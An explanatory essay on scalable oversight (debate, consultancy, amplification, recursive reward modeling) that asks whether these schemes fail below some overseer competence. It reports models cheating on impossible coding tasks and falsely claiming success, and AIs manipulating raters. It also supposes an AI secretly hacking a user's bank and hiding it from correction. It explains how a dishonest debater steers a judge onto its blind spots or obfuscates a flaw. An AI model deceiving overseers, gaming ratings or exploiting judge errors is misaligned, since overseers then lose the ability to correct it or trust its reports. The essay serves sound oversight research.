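# Is there a minimum overseer competence below which oversight schemes break?

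## What does it mean for an overseer to be competent enough?

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that studies how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Its best-known proposals are debate, amplification and recursive reward modeling. In each, the overseer, who may be a person or a weaker model, still decides whether an AI's work is good, but has AI help that makes the decision easier. Since the first paper on debate in 2018, it has been an open question whether these proposals work for any overseer or only for one above some level of ability.

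Training needs an overseer because developers improve a model by rating its output and adjusting the model to make highly rated output more likely. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where the rating can come from. A program can determine who won a game of Go. No such program exists for driving well, so people demonstrate the task or judge the result. No single person can carry out or evaluate tasks such as designing a transit system or setting economic policy. Waiting for results is little help, since new data on a transit system take ten years to arrive. Developers can instead use a measurable proxy, such as how satisfied users say they are, but a system that maximises the proxy may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

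Human ratings have a similar weakness. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if raters cannot tell true output from false, training teaches a model to sound truthful, not necessarily to be truthful. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why more capable AI makes this worse. Capable systems produce more complex work, which takes more effort to evaluate, and training for approval removes the errors that reviewers notice, so the remaining ones are concentrated where reviewers are least likely to look. The paper cites tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Reviewers still catch many such errors fairly easily, but Bowkis and colleagues expect that to change as tasks get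 harder to verify.

### Four arrangements for one holiday

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) explains its proposal with the question of where to go on vacation. The person asking can compare two destinations but does not know every relevant fact about them.

In a debate, two AIs each state an answer and then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. A judge picks the winner, and one side's gain is the other's loss. Suppose a traveller asks where to go on holiday, and one AI answers Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, but the first AI objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks, and if no better objection follows, Bali wins. The judge has to assess only the line of argument that both opponents thought decisive, not everything one could say about Alaska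 and Bali. The scheme depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that holds, AIs trained to win debates should learn to be honest. In the original proposal the debaters choose their own answers and may even agree, whereas experimenters usually assign one of them the wrong answer.

In consultancy, a single AI argues for Bali with no opponent. The judge may ask questions, but the passport comes up only if the judge thinks of it. Michael and colleagues introduced this arrangement as a comparison for debate, with the consultant assigned the wrong answer half the time. They meant it as a worst-case version of training on human ratings, where a single AI is also rewarded for being believed. Consultancy is also close to how people ordinarily use AI, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) applies the term to a person deciding whether to accept one model's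 answer.

In amplification, the overseer acts more like a manager than a judge. The traveller splits the question into easier ones (what each trip costs, what the weather is like in January, which documents each country requires), gives them to copies of the AI and combines the replies into a recommendation. Developers then train the AI to produce that recommendation directly, and the improved AI helps with harder questions in the next round. According to Christiano and colleagues, the key assumption is that a person coordinating several copies must do better than one copy alone. The advantage can be small and the teamwork inefficient, as long as there is some improvement for the AI to learn from.

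*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes recursive reward modeling for tasks that a person cannot evaluate unaided. In plain reward modeling, a person's feedback trains a second model, which then rewards the AI in the person's place. The recursive version adds helpers that the person has already trained on narrower tasks. Suppose the AI has to plan a three-week trip with forty bookings. The helpers check the connections, add up the costs and summarise the entry rules, and the traveller uses their reports to rate the plan. The original example is a fantasy novel, with helpers that summarise the plot and check the grammar. Leike and colleagues assume that for many tasks evaluating a result is easier than producing it.

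### The threshold hypothesis

This help is useless to a traveller who is told about the passport but cannot see that it matters. Irving and colleagues raise the problem under the heading "Maybe humans believe whatever they want to hear?" If an AI opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, an honest opponent may find no argument that changes the judge's mind. People tend to judge an argument more by whether they already accept its conclusion than by whether the conclusion follows, which psychologists call belief bias. Irving and colleagues respond to this worry with a result from complexity theory, which the next section explains. They infer from it that there is "some threshold of judge performance" above which only the capacity of the AIs limits what debate can do in practice. They leave the question of whether humans are above that threshold to experiment.

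That inference gives a reason to think that some judge would be good enough, but it doesn't show what happens with a judge who falls slightly short.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) describes debate as an amplifier that gives some judges reasoning power they lack on their own. An honest debater can direct a judge who can check facts but does not know where to look, and a biased judge who is willing to adjust will do so once somebody exposes the bias. But if a judge happily accepts misleading evidence for a favourite view and will not listen to an explanation of what is wrong with it, the best strategy is to reinforce the bias, and debaters trained to win will find that strategy. If this is right, debate works for judges above some threshold of ability and fails for those below it.

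Irving and Askell call the threshold model "only intuition" and give two ways it could be wrong. The intermediate region could be very large, so that debate works somewhat for a wide range of judges and there is no sharp threshold. Or the threshold could vary so much between questions that even quite strong judges aren't good enough for many of them. The second possibility is more awkward because a judge who passes a test on one set of questions might fail on the next. A post from the UK AI Security Institute, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, shows how this could happen. It restates the requirement on the human as a maximum error rate, where the human may be wrong on a small fraction of questions and nobody knows which ones. But the error rate depends on which questions are asked. People might be reliable on the questions they normally meet, while trained debaters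 steer them towards strange questions that they almost always get wrong.

### Three ways to break

"Breaks" can mean at least three things, and a result that shows one of them need not show the others.

In the mildest kind of failure, the overseer is right no more often with the scheme than without it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between two statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, before and after an exchange with AIs. With consultancy, 51.3% of their answers were correct before and 48.8% after, a difference well within chance. In a comparable group, debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%.

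A scheme can also make an overseer less accurate than it would be alone. In the same study, Gemma-3-4B, a small open model used as a judge, was right 72.3% of the time on its own and 47.5% after reading the debates, which is about chance. Irving and colleagues remark that an honest admission of ignorance is fine, while successful lies could be disastrous. This failure is the more dangerous one because an overseer who has been persuaded to abandon correct answers may not know that anything went wrong.

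The last meaning concerns whether a scheme that helps today will help less as AIs get stronger. Michael and colleagues compared human debaters with GPT-4, a weaker debater, and found evidence that debate becomes more accurate and consultancy less accurate as debaters become more skilled. The judges' mistakes were consistent with this. About half of the mistakes in human consultancies arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence, which a more skilled consultant would do better. Nearly half of those in human debates came from slips by the honest debater, which more skill should reduce.

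Whether an overseer counts as competent enough depends on the comparison as much as on the meaning of the term. Many studies test whether debate beats consultancy, but debate can do so even when the judge is less accurate under both than alone. In the study by Carro and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy as a judge fell from 84.4% alone to 76.6% under consultancy, and from 85.3% alone to 79.0% under debate. The difference between the two final accuracies was not statistically reliable.

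### Floor, gap and hidden coin

An oversight scheme may break because the overseer is too weak in absolute terms, because it is too weak for the particular AI, or because it had no information to judge the AI by.

Chess separates the first two. A toddler who does not know how the pieces move will not play better against a weaker opponent; that is a competence floor. A club player who beats the neighbours and loses to a grandmaster faces a capability gap. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, build both into one model of oversight as a game between a guard and an opponent who tries to get past it. Below some minimum of general ability, the guard's skill at the game sits flat at its lowest value (the toddler is their example). The outcome then depends on the difference between the two players' ratings, as in chess:

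P(guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

Here E_G is the guard's rating and E_H is the opponent's. A guard with an equal rating wins half the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins about one game in eleven. If oversight requires a fixed minimum competence, an overseer below that minimum must be improved, but if success depends on the gap between overseer and AI, the gap can also be closed by having the overseer supervise a less capable AI.

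Separating the effect of an overseer's own ability from the effect of the gap between it and the AI requires keeping the overseer fixed and changing the AI, or the reverse. Experimenters have rarely done this cleanly. Wang (2026) tried it in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* with small models trained to win the approval of fixed AI judges, but could not formally separate the two effects.

Debate also needs debaters who know more than the judge. Otherwise, Irving and Askell note, asking directly is enough. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Elasky and colleagues tested debate on code and logic problems, with one AI proposing an answer and another criticising it. Debate beat consultancy only where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong, and where the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to verify. A null result may therefore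 mean that the judge was too good for the critic to help, rather than too weak.

In the remaining case, the judge fails for lack of evidence, regardless of ability. If two debaters see a coin land and disagree about whether it came up heads, a judge who didn't see it can't tell who is right, however brilliant, because there is nothing to check. Very little evidence can be enough to make the dispute decidable. Irving and colleagues built a game in which two people argue over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal one pixel to the judge. In informal play the honest side usually won, because it could force the liar to commit to claims about smaller and smaller regions until a single pixel settled the dispute. When judges fail on a task like the coin toss, the cause is the evidence missing from the task, so the result doesn't establish a competence floor.

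### What competence consists of

So far "ability" has stood for several things that do not always go together. Knowledge is the easiest to measure, since it is most of what solo accuracy captures, but it is a poor guide to how well someone judges. In the trial by Michael and colleagues, the questions were about fictional stories the judges had not read, and in 91% of debates the judges began with odds between 45% and 55%. Debate helped them even though they knew next to nothing at the start. Gemma-3-4B started with a good deal of knowledge and lost it. Irving and Askell also distinguish knowledge from judging ability, and add that expert political forecasters may do worse than non-experts.

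The judges in that trial did have the skills to follow an argument, notice which objection went unanswered, and check a quotation against the claim it was meant to support. A traveller who has never heard of expedited passports can still see that a two-week service answers the objection about the passport, if there is a way to confirm that the service exists.

An overseer who lacks time can easily seem to lack skill. Michael and colleagues penalized their judges slightly for every extra round, to mimic a real overseer's limited patience. In a third of the mistaken verdicts, the judge had stopped after a single round or immediately after switching sides, before the debaters could respond to the judge's final reasoning. Some of those judges may have been competent but rushed.

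Resistance to bias comes closest to what Irving and Askell had in mind, and it can vary while the other parts of an overseer's competence stay fixed. Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either a correct or a mistaken general belief about each topic before it judged. After the debates, accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with the correct belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with the mistaken one. The model, questions and debates were the same in both conditions, and debate slightly reinforced whichever belief the judge had been given. An instruction to believe something is a crude substitute for a real prejudice, and not every model behaved this way. With the same mistaken beliefs, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%.

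## What must a debate judge be able to do?

The argument that some judge is good enough for debate comes from computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a fast, simple program and worked out which questions it could settle by judging a debate. They found that the program can be far weaker than the debaters, but it must never be wrong about the last step of a debate. Later work has only partly relaxed that condition.

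### P, NP and PSPACE

A problem is in the class P if a program can solve it in polynomial time, which means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or cube. Sorting a list is in P. A problem is in NP if a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one takes far longer. A completed sudoku, for example, is easy to check even if it was hard to fill in. PSPACE contains every problem a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is working out who wins a game of Go under perfect play, if the rules limit the number of moves. PSPACE includes both P and NP, and most researchers believe it is much larger than either.

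Irving and colleagues match these classes to ways of supervising an AI. A polynomial-time judge who answers alone can settle only questions in P. If a single AI proposes an answer and the judge checks it, the judge can settle questions in NP. If an opponent can then reply once, the judge can settle questions of the form "is there a proposal that no reply can beat?" A traveller who can only compare two destinations could use this to find the best of thousands, because an AI that names any other destination loses to an opponent that names a better one. Each further exchange adds another layer of "is there a move such that, whatever the reply...". If the number of exchanges can grow polynomially with the size of the question, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE.

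The proof is short because theorists already knew that every PSPACE problem can be rewritten as a game of this kind, with a final position that a polynomial-time program can score. The debaters make the moves, and the judge only has to score the final position. Under perfect play, the debater with the correct answer wins. As in the holiday debate, the judge sees only the line of argument that the debaters chose. Similarly, a novice can tell which of two Go champions won by counting the points, without understanding the moves.

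The theorem lets the designer choose a judge program to suit each problem. Human judges can't be tailored in this way, so the theorem doesn't establish whether a person can do the same job.

### Counting primes

Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the primes below a very large number. The best method they cite takes roughly as many steps as the square root of that number, which is infeasible for a hundred-digit number.

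In the debate, one AI (the claimant) states the total and how many primes are in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must also be wrong, and the other AI (the challenger) picks a half with a wrong count. The claimant then splits that half, and they continue until a single number is left.

There are six primes below 16. Suppose the claimant says there are seven, with four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. The first count is right, so the challenger picks the second. The claimant splits it into two primes from 8 to 11 and one from 12 to 15. The challenger picks 8 to 11, where the only prime is 11. The claimant then says that one of 8 and 9 is prime and one of 10 and 11 is prime. The challenger picks 8 and 9, and the claimant has to say that 9 is prime. The judge has only had to add a few small numbers and now has to check whether 9 is prime. It is 3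 times 3, so the claimant loses.

Each exchange halves the range, so a range containing a hundred-digit number of integers takes about 330 exchanges. The judge could never count the primes in that range and doesn't need to know how the debaters counted them.

### What the proof takes for granted

The proof assumes that the debate ends at a step the judge can check and that the judge rules on it correctly. It also assumes that the challenger knows which half of the range contains the lie, so the challenger must be able to count the primes too. In this game a lie can always be refuted, because if the total is false, the count for at least one half must be false. For arguments in ordinary language, Irving and colleagues present the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie as a hypothesis to test.

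They add that the debaters should be about equally strong, since a much stronger one could tell lies that the other cannot refute. Using the same model on both sides meets this requirement. However, Bowkis and colleagues warn that shared weights and training data may make AIs' outputs more correlated than humans', so a challenger may overlook exactly what the claimant overlooked.

A human judge has to do several things that a program does automatically. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. The debate narrows to whether the "free functor" from sets to groups is unique. Both debaters agree that this functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. A judge who knows basic mathematics but not what a functor is can still see that the conclusion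 follows. They concede that this may leave readers uneasy, since a debater might slip in a statement that looks logical but contains a hidden flaw.

Long debates are also hard to judge. The theorem still holds for a judge who can follow only three statements at a time in a debate of a hundred, but people who judge this way may make more mistakes. Judges should also give the win to a debater who refutes one of the opponent's points, even if the opponent's other points sound more convincing, and human judges may find that hard to accept. They should reward a debater who shows that the question cannot be settled, but not one who merely says so.

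### Why average accuracy is the wrong measure

Suppose the judge in the prime-counting debate is right about every number except 91, which it believes is prime. A claimant who wants to overstate the total by one can assign the extra prime to the half that contains 91 each time the range is split. The challenger correctly follows the false count down to 91, where the judge rules for the claimant. The claimant wins even though the judge's average accuracy is almost perfect, because the claimant chooses where to put the error.

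The same thing can happen with less extreme numbers. Suppose a judge is right on 95% of final claims, and a liar can steer the debate to any of 20 of them. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance that the judge is wrong on at least one is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. For a judge who is right on 99% of claims, the chance is still 18%. Reducing it to 5% would require a judge who is right on about 99.7%.

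These figures give the chance that a weak spot exists. The liar still has to find it, but training helps because it rewards whatever has persuaded the judge before. Real errors are also unlikely to be independent. A judge with one mistaken belief will be wrong on every claim that depends on it, which makes the weak spot easier to find and reuse.

An honest opponent can prevent the steering if it has another argument to make. In the debate about 91, the challenger can add that 7 times 13 is 91, and then the judge only has to multiply. In the original proposal, a debate ends when one side no longer expects a further statement to change the judge's mind, so a misjudged claim does no harm if the honest side can break it down into something the judge gets right. Having more than one refutation also helps. If every lie has two independent refutations, and the judge misjudges each with a probability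 of 5%, both fail only 0.25% of the time. The chance that at least one of 20 lies succeeds then falls from 64% to about 5%.

Neither remedy works if the judge rejects the premises that every refutation depends on. Irving and colleagues suggest a majority vote among several judges, which removes random slips but not a misconception that most of the judges share. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* formalizes this distinction by modeling a person as a function that assigns a probability to each possible answer to a question. Asking the question enough times overcomes the randomness, but if the most probable answer is wrong, repetition doesn't correct it. Wei Dai, commenting on the post, asked how to decide what error rate to allow. By the arithmetic above, that depends on how many final claims a liar can reach.

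### A judge of handwritten digits

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with a judge that was often wrong. They used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that saw only four or six pixels of each image and had learned to name the digit from pixels picked at random from its strokes. The two debaters saw the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge. Neither could lie about a pixel, but the dishonest debater could choose misleading ones. Both used a search program that tested thousands of continuations on the judge before each move, so the dishonest debater could exploit the judge's weaknesses.

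In one version, the liar had to name a false digit at the start and keep to it. In the other, it won if the judge settled on any wrong digit, so it could adapt its lie to the honest debater's moves.

| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Debate, liar free to adapt | Debate, liar committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

With commitment, the judge compared only two digits at a time instead of ten, but the honest debater scored on an image only if it beat the liar on all nine false digits, so the gain is real, at least for digits. A judge that is wrong more than half the time alone can still support a fairly accurate debate, provided it is good at the comparisons an honest debater can force on it.

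The judge's errors on random pixels were spread over many digits, but the lies that succeeded were concentrated on 8 and 9. A 5 was particularly easy to pass off as an 8, and a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues attribute this to a rule that debaters could reveal only pixels in the strokes of the digit. The best proof that a 5 is not an 8 is an empty spot where the 8 would have ink, which the honest debater wasn't allowed to show.

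With six pixels, debates judged by the same network reached the right answer on 74% or 89% of the images, depending on a single rule. Another rule probably explains many of the remaining errors. If debate has a competence floor, it depends on the rules as well as the judge, so testing the judge alone could not have located it.

### Running out of patience

Even a judge who never makes a mistake may not have time to hear everything. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, studied a perfectly rational judge with limited patience. In their model, the world is a long list of facts, and the answer to the question depends on some of them. Each debater can reveal N facts, one per turn. Debaters gain nothing by lying about a fact, because the judge can check it. The judge starts with correct probabilities, updates them correctly on each fact, and favours the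 debater whose answer is closer to the resulting estimate.

If each debater can reveal N facts and the answer depends on N or fewer, the truth wins, since either debater can reveal all of them without the other's help. With one more relevant fact, the outcome can be as wrong as the scale allows. Suppose the question is whether all forty bookings for a trip are valid, and each debater has 39 turns. The debater who truthfully says yes has to show that all forty are valid, while the opponent only has to avoid mentioning any of them. Similarly, if the question is whether an odd or even number of 40 statements are true, knowing 39 of them may not help the judge at all. A debater can also waste the other's turns by raising unlikely problems, each of which takes a turn to explain away.

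Debate does better when each fact is an independent piece of evidence, as when someone weighs the pros and cons of a car. The judge can then add up the evidence for each side. Both sides start with their strongest points, so the judge can stop as soon as the losing side's remaining points are too weak to change the outcome.

The model makes the judge's task harder than in a real debate in one respect, because the debaters can only reveal facts. In the debates that Irving and colleagues propose, the challenger could ask which booking is invalid, and the liar would have to name one. Kovařík and Carey think such commitments are critical to the success of debate, which fits the results with the digits. But the model also makes the task easier by leaving out judges' biases. Kovařík and Carey leave biased judges to future work, but they suspect that with such judges, the failures they found only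 in the worst cases might become normal.

They also propose a warning sign that can be checked without knowing the ground truth. If the outcome changes a lot when the debaters speak in the opposite order, the debate is probably far from finding the truth. In the digit experiment, order mattered more when the honest debater won less often. With six pixels and no commitment, the honest debater won 81.5% of the time when it moved second and 67.4% when it moved first. With commitment, the figures were 90.4% and 87.4%.

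### Flaws that neither debater can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes trials in which people debated physics questions in front of human judges. The dishonest debaters found many tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. For example, a debater could make an ambiguous statement and decide later what it had meant. To prevent this, a rule called cross-examination lets the opponent question a saved copy of the debater that doesn't know how the debate continued.

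One trick remained, which Barnes and Christiano call the obfuscated argument. The liar gives a long argument with a mistake somewhere in it, and neither debater knows where. Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large number known to have prime factors that nobody has found. The liar claims that it has no factor below some number X and none above X, and therefore has none at all. The honest debater can prove that one of the claims is false, but can't tell which without getting closer to finding the factors. If it guesses, the liar splits the range again. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to fool a judge, since an honest debater could explain that factors are hard to find. But they could not see how to tell the liar's arguments about physics from honest ones.

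But honest arguments can look the same. Two honest arguments from the trials already had about thirty steps each when less than half of the argument had been worked out. The debaters' largest disagreement over any final step was whether it was about 100% or 96% certain. That gap matters because an argument with thirty independent steps, each 96% certain, has only a 29% chance of having every step right. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a step, which Barnes and Christiano consider probably unreasonable.

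A better judge would help little here, because nobody can point to the false step. The judge might well recognise it if somebody did. When debate fails for this reason, that failure is not evidence of a competence floor.

The original debate theorem assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if debaters are limited to polynomial time, debate can be trusted only on questions in a much smaller class called MA, roughly those for which someone can write out a complete argument short enough for the judge to check.

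### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) accepts that restriction and asks how little human judgement is then enough. In the simplest version of the scheme, the claimant writes down every step of its work, the challenger points to one that is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The number of human judgements stays the same no matter how long the work is. The honest debater needs little more computation than the task requires, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power.

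Their proof treats human judgement as an oracle, a black box that returns an answer to any question. The proof assumes that the whole argument can be written in steps that a person could check, and that the debaters can accurately predict what a person would say about each step. In the simplest version, the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, and that answer is correct by definition.

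A second version allows human raters to give different answers. Suppose an AI is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and has to leave out any study with a clear flaw in its methods. The claimant predicts that 75% of people would find such a flaw in a particular study. If the challenger objects, human raters look at the study, and the claimant wins if the proportion who see a flaw is close enough to 75%.

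This works only if the final conclusion isn't too sensitive to small changes in the raters' answers. A number K measures that sensitivity. If the probability of each answer shifts by at most one percentage point, the probability of the conclusion can shift by at most K points. When the condition holds, the honest side wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate raises that figure. The number of human ratings needed grows with the square of K but not with the length of the work. For K = 1, the published formula calls for about 20 million ratings of the disputed step, which is far too many to be practical.

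The theorem therefore allows for judges who disagree or are inconsistent, but not for judges who are all wrong in the same way, because it treats whatever raters tend to say as the truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if the oracle answers some subset of questions wrongly, as with the judge who believes that 91 is prime.

### Putting odds on the flaw

Writing out every step is impractical for very long arguments, which is why researchers originally wanted to split them up. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to splitting but no longer requires the challenger to know where the flaw is. One AI, the prover, divides its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. The prover then picks one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low, and the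 debate continues with that smaller claim. In the last round, a human judges how far off the estimator was.

Suppose that a dishonest prover divides the search for a factor into ten ranges and claims that each one contains no factor. The estimator can tell that one of these claims is false, but neither it nor the prover can tell which. The estimator therefore gives each claim a 10% chance of being false. Whichever range the prover picks probably contains no factor, so the estimate is off by only ten percentage points and the prover gains little. If the same thing happens in the next round, the error is about one point.

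The estimator can defeat an honest argument in the same way if the argument collapses as soon as one small claim fails. The scheme therefore guarantees a win for an honest prover only if the argument is "stable", meaning that small doubts about its parts add up to only a small doubt about the whole. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug support a conclusion. That conclusion is stable, because a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. A long mathematical proof may not be stable. The scheme rejects unstable arguments, including correct ones. The 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the original definition of stability that had affected the main theorem.

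The judge has little to do in this scheme but must do it perfectly, because human judgement appears only in the last round, where the proof treats it as the ground truth. The guarantee is also only an average one. The rewards should lead the prover to answer correctly on almost all questions of the kind used in training, but this does not mean that the judge can tell who is right in every debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave systematic human error to future work. Bowkis and colleagues also doubt that existing debate schemes have a good way to combine correlated pieces of evidence.

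### Twenty bits

The most recent result, in *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), is about how many bits (single yes-or-no values) of a debate the judge must read. The paper represents a computation as a network of simple logical operations, each with two inputs and one output. The claimant writes down the result of every operation, and the challenger names one that is wrong. The judge reads the name, looks up that operation's output and two inputs, and checks whether the output follows from the inputs.

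Naming one operation among a million takes 20 bits, so the judge reads 23 bits in all. For a trillion operations, the judge reads 43. The paper proves that for every question debate can settle efficiently, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's size, and that no debate can manage with many fewer if the answer depends on the whole input. Letting the judge choose at random where to look barely reduces the number of bits needed.

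This demands very little of the judge's time and knowledge, but the judge must get each of the few checks right. A judge who misread one bit in a hundred would make at least one mistake in about a third of debates that required reading 43 bits. The proof assumes that the judge makes no such mistakes. It also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so it does not deal with obfuscated arguments. The open problems that Brown-Cohen and colleagues list include debaters with limited computing power and questions that call for human values.

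## What do amplification and recursive reward modeling need from the human?

The overseer in amplification has to think of the right questions, and the overseer in recursive reward modeling has to know which aspects of the work the helpers should check. A debate judge, by contrast, can wait for an opponent to point out a flaw. Theorists have studied the demands of amplification more closely than those of recursive reward modeling, and one of their concepts formalizes the idea of a competence threshold.

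### What a team of copies can reach

Christiano describes amplification in terms of policies, where a policy is a rule for what an AI does in every situation. If A is the AI's policy, the amplified policy A⁺ is whatever a person can produce within a fixed time limit with the help of many copies of A. For example, if an AI can't say whether salt or sugar dissolves better in water, a person can ask it how to measure solubility, and then how much of each dissolves in a litre. The AI answers 360 grams of salt and two kilograms of sugar, and the person concludes that sugar is about six times as soluble.

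One policy is at least as good as another if people would be at least as happy with it in every situation likely to arise. A policy C is reachable from A if A⁺, the amplified version of A, is at least as good as C, or if some intermediate policy B is reachable from A and C is reachable from B. Developers could then get from A to C by repeatedly amplifying the AI and training it to match the result. Ideally, they could start with an AI that does nothing and reach every policy.

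An obstruction divides policies into a low group and a high group, such that amplifying a low policy never gives one as good as any in the high group. If amplification cannot reach some policy, an obstruction exists. An obstruction is therefore a competence threshold in a strict sense, because a system that starts below it stays below it, however many rounds of amplification developers run.

The obstructions depend largely on the human. If the AI starts out doing nothing, the first round produces only what the person can do alone, and every later round only adds decisions by that person or imitations of them. Christiano and colleagues expect successful training to approximate an exponentially large team of copies of the person, so anything such a team could never do is out of reach.

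Some obstacles don't depend on the human's ability. Suppose a person has a yes-or-no reaction to any string of digits read aloud at one digit per second, but can't explain the reaction. If the person can listen for only an hour, nobody can find out how they would react to a string of more than 3,600 digits. Adding copies of the person doesn't help, because none of them hears the whole string.

Christiano also gives an example in which ability matters. Copies of a person who has never learned calculus, each working for a single day, have to write a very good textbook on general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. Splitting the book into chapters is easy, but a chapter on curved space needs calculus, and learning enough of it takes longer than a day. A copy can leave notes for the next one, but that copy also has only a day and must spend part of it reading them. If the theory takes a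 year to learn, the notes would have to compress that year into something a beginner can absorb in a few hours. Otherwise no copy ever understands the theory, and the understanding has to be spread across many copies who must still write individual sentences correctly. Christiano says this sounds hard, and he considers concepts slightly too complicated for any one copy the most interesting obstacle to work on.

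This is the mildest way for a scheme to break. The team fails to write the textbook, but nothing so far suggests that it would write a dangerous one.

### Questions too simple to split

Security is a separate requirement. Christiano calls an agent corrigible if it cooperates with the person it works for, which means being honest, volunteering useful information and following instructions. An attack is a series of messages that makes the agent stop cooperating, such as a clever argument that persuades an overseer to sabotage the work. Majority voting among copies does not prevent this, because an argument that corrupts one copy will also corrupt the others.

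As a defence, Christiano proposes keeping dangerous messages from reaching any single copy. Suppose a team can split any question whose complexity is above some base level k₀ into strictly simpler ones. Questions at the base level are too simple to split, so a single copy has to answer them. Let k_A be the complexity of the simplest attack on one person. If k_A is greater than k₀, the team can split any question complex enough to contain an attack into pieces too simple to contain one. An attack on the team must then be more complex than an attack on one person. Building teams out of teams raises the required complexity again, and Christiano hopes that eventually no attack will be feasible.

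If k_A is no greater than k₀, the argument fails at its base case, because one of the questions that nobody can split may itself be an attack. The base case therefore sets an explicit competence floor. A single question that corrupts the overseer is enough to break the argument, so average performance doesn't matter here, just as it didn't for the debate judge who believed that 91 was prime.

To measure complexity, Christiano imagines a person making up questions at random, sometimes by thinking of a bigger question and taking a part of it. If μ(Q) is the probability that this produces the question Q, then the complexity of Q is

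k(Q) = −log μ(Q)

so unlikely questions are more complex. Part of a question tends to be simpler than the whole because it could have come from many different wholes. Asking when something happened could help to establish whether it caused the Great Depression or whether it was a result of the Spanish flu. If each question has 16 parts, each part has to lose about five bits of information about the whole for the argument to work. Christiano doesn't think this is the right definition and expects that researchers can find a better one.

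Researchers could test for this floor directly. Christiano estimates that a person making up a question every 30 seconds during working hours would get through about 200,000 a year, so ten people would need 50 years to check 100 million. He suspects that with some effort they could find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as by picking questions at random, which would cut the search to between three weeks and five years. He would be surprised if the search turned up an attack on a careful overseer, such as a thoughtful AI researcher who knows about all the problems anyone has thought of. He feels fairly safe relying on 10⁸ questions and unsafe relying on 10³⁰, and he is not sure where in between the attacks would begin.

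### Reading the whole brief or ten words of it

This defence changes the kind of overseer that amplification needs, as William Saunders points out in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*. A high-bandwidth overseer is a person who has between 15 minutes and a day and can read as much of the material as time allows. The main requirement is that the person tries to be helpful, though the scheme also needs tasks that such people can split up. A low-bandwidth overseer can see only inputs from a limited set and passes everything else between copies without looking at it. Saunders works out how much material Christiano's two figures correspond to:

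| Kind of input | 10⁸ possible inputs | 10³⁰ possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Any words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 words | 7 words |
| Any lowercase letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
| Greyscale image with 16 shades | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

An overseer in the range that Christiano considers safe could read about ten words of ordinary English at a time. With so few possible inputs, developers could record the person's response to each one and replace the person with a table of those responses. Saunders concludes that anyone who doubts that copies of such a table could do a task should also doubt that a low-bandwidth overseer could.

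The restriction removes a lot of what makes a person useful. Wei Dai gives the example of a translator, who can see what a French sentence means but can't write down the knowledge that makes this possible, so copies who each see a fragment can't use it. Christiano says that after enough rounds the system might know no French and have to recommend consulting a dictionary. He thinks this may be acceptable if the system learns to make good use of outside information, including human experts.

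Wei Dai argues that the overseer's ability to cooperate would suffer in the same way. Working out what somebody wants takes common sense about people, which is also hard to write down. An overseer who sees only fragments would take requests too literally and miss ambiguities. Suppose someone asks an AI to make some money, and it secretly hacks the person's bank because it doesn't know the person would object. Christiano calls this a failure of competence, though it would be a failure of corrigibility if the AI had kept the hack secret to avoid being corrected. He thinks a competent system could probably avoid such a mistake, and that the mistake would not be severe enough to stop the system from improving. If he is right, an overseer may need less ability to keep an AI from working against its user than to make it understand what the user wants.

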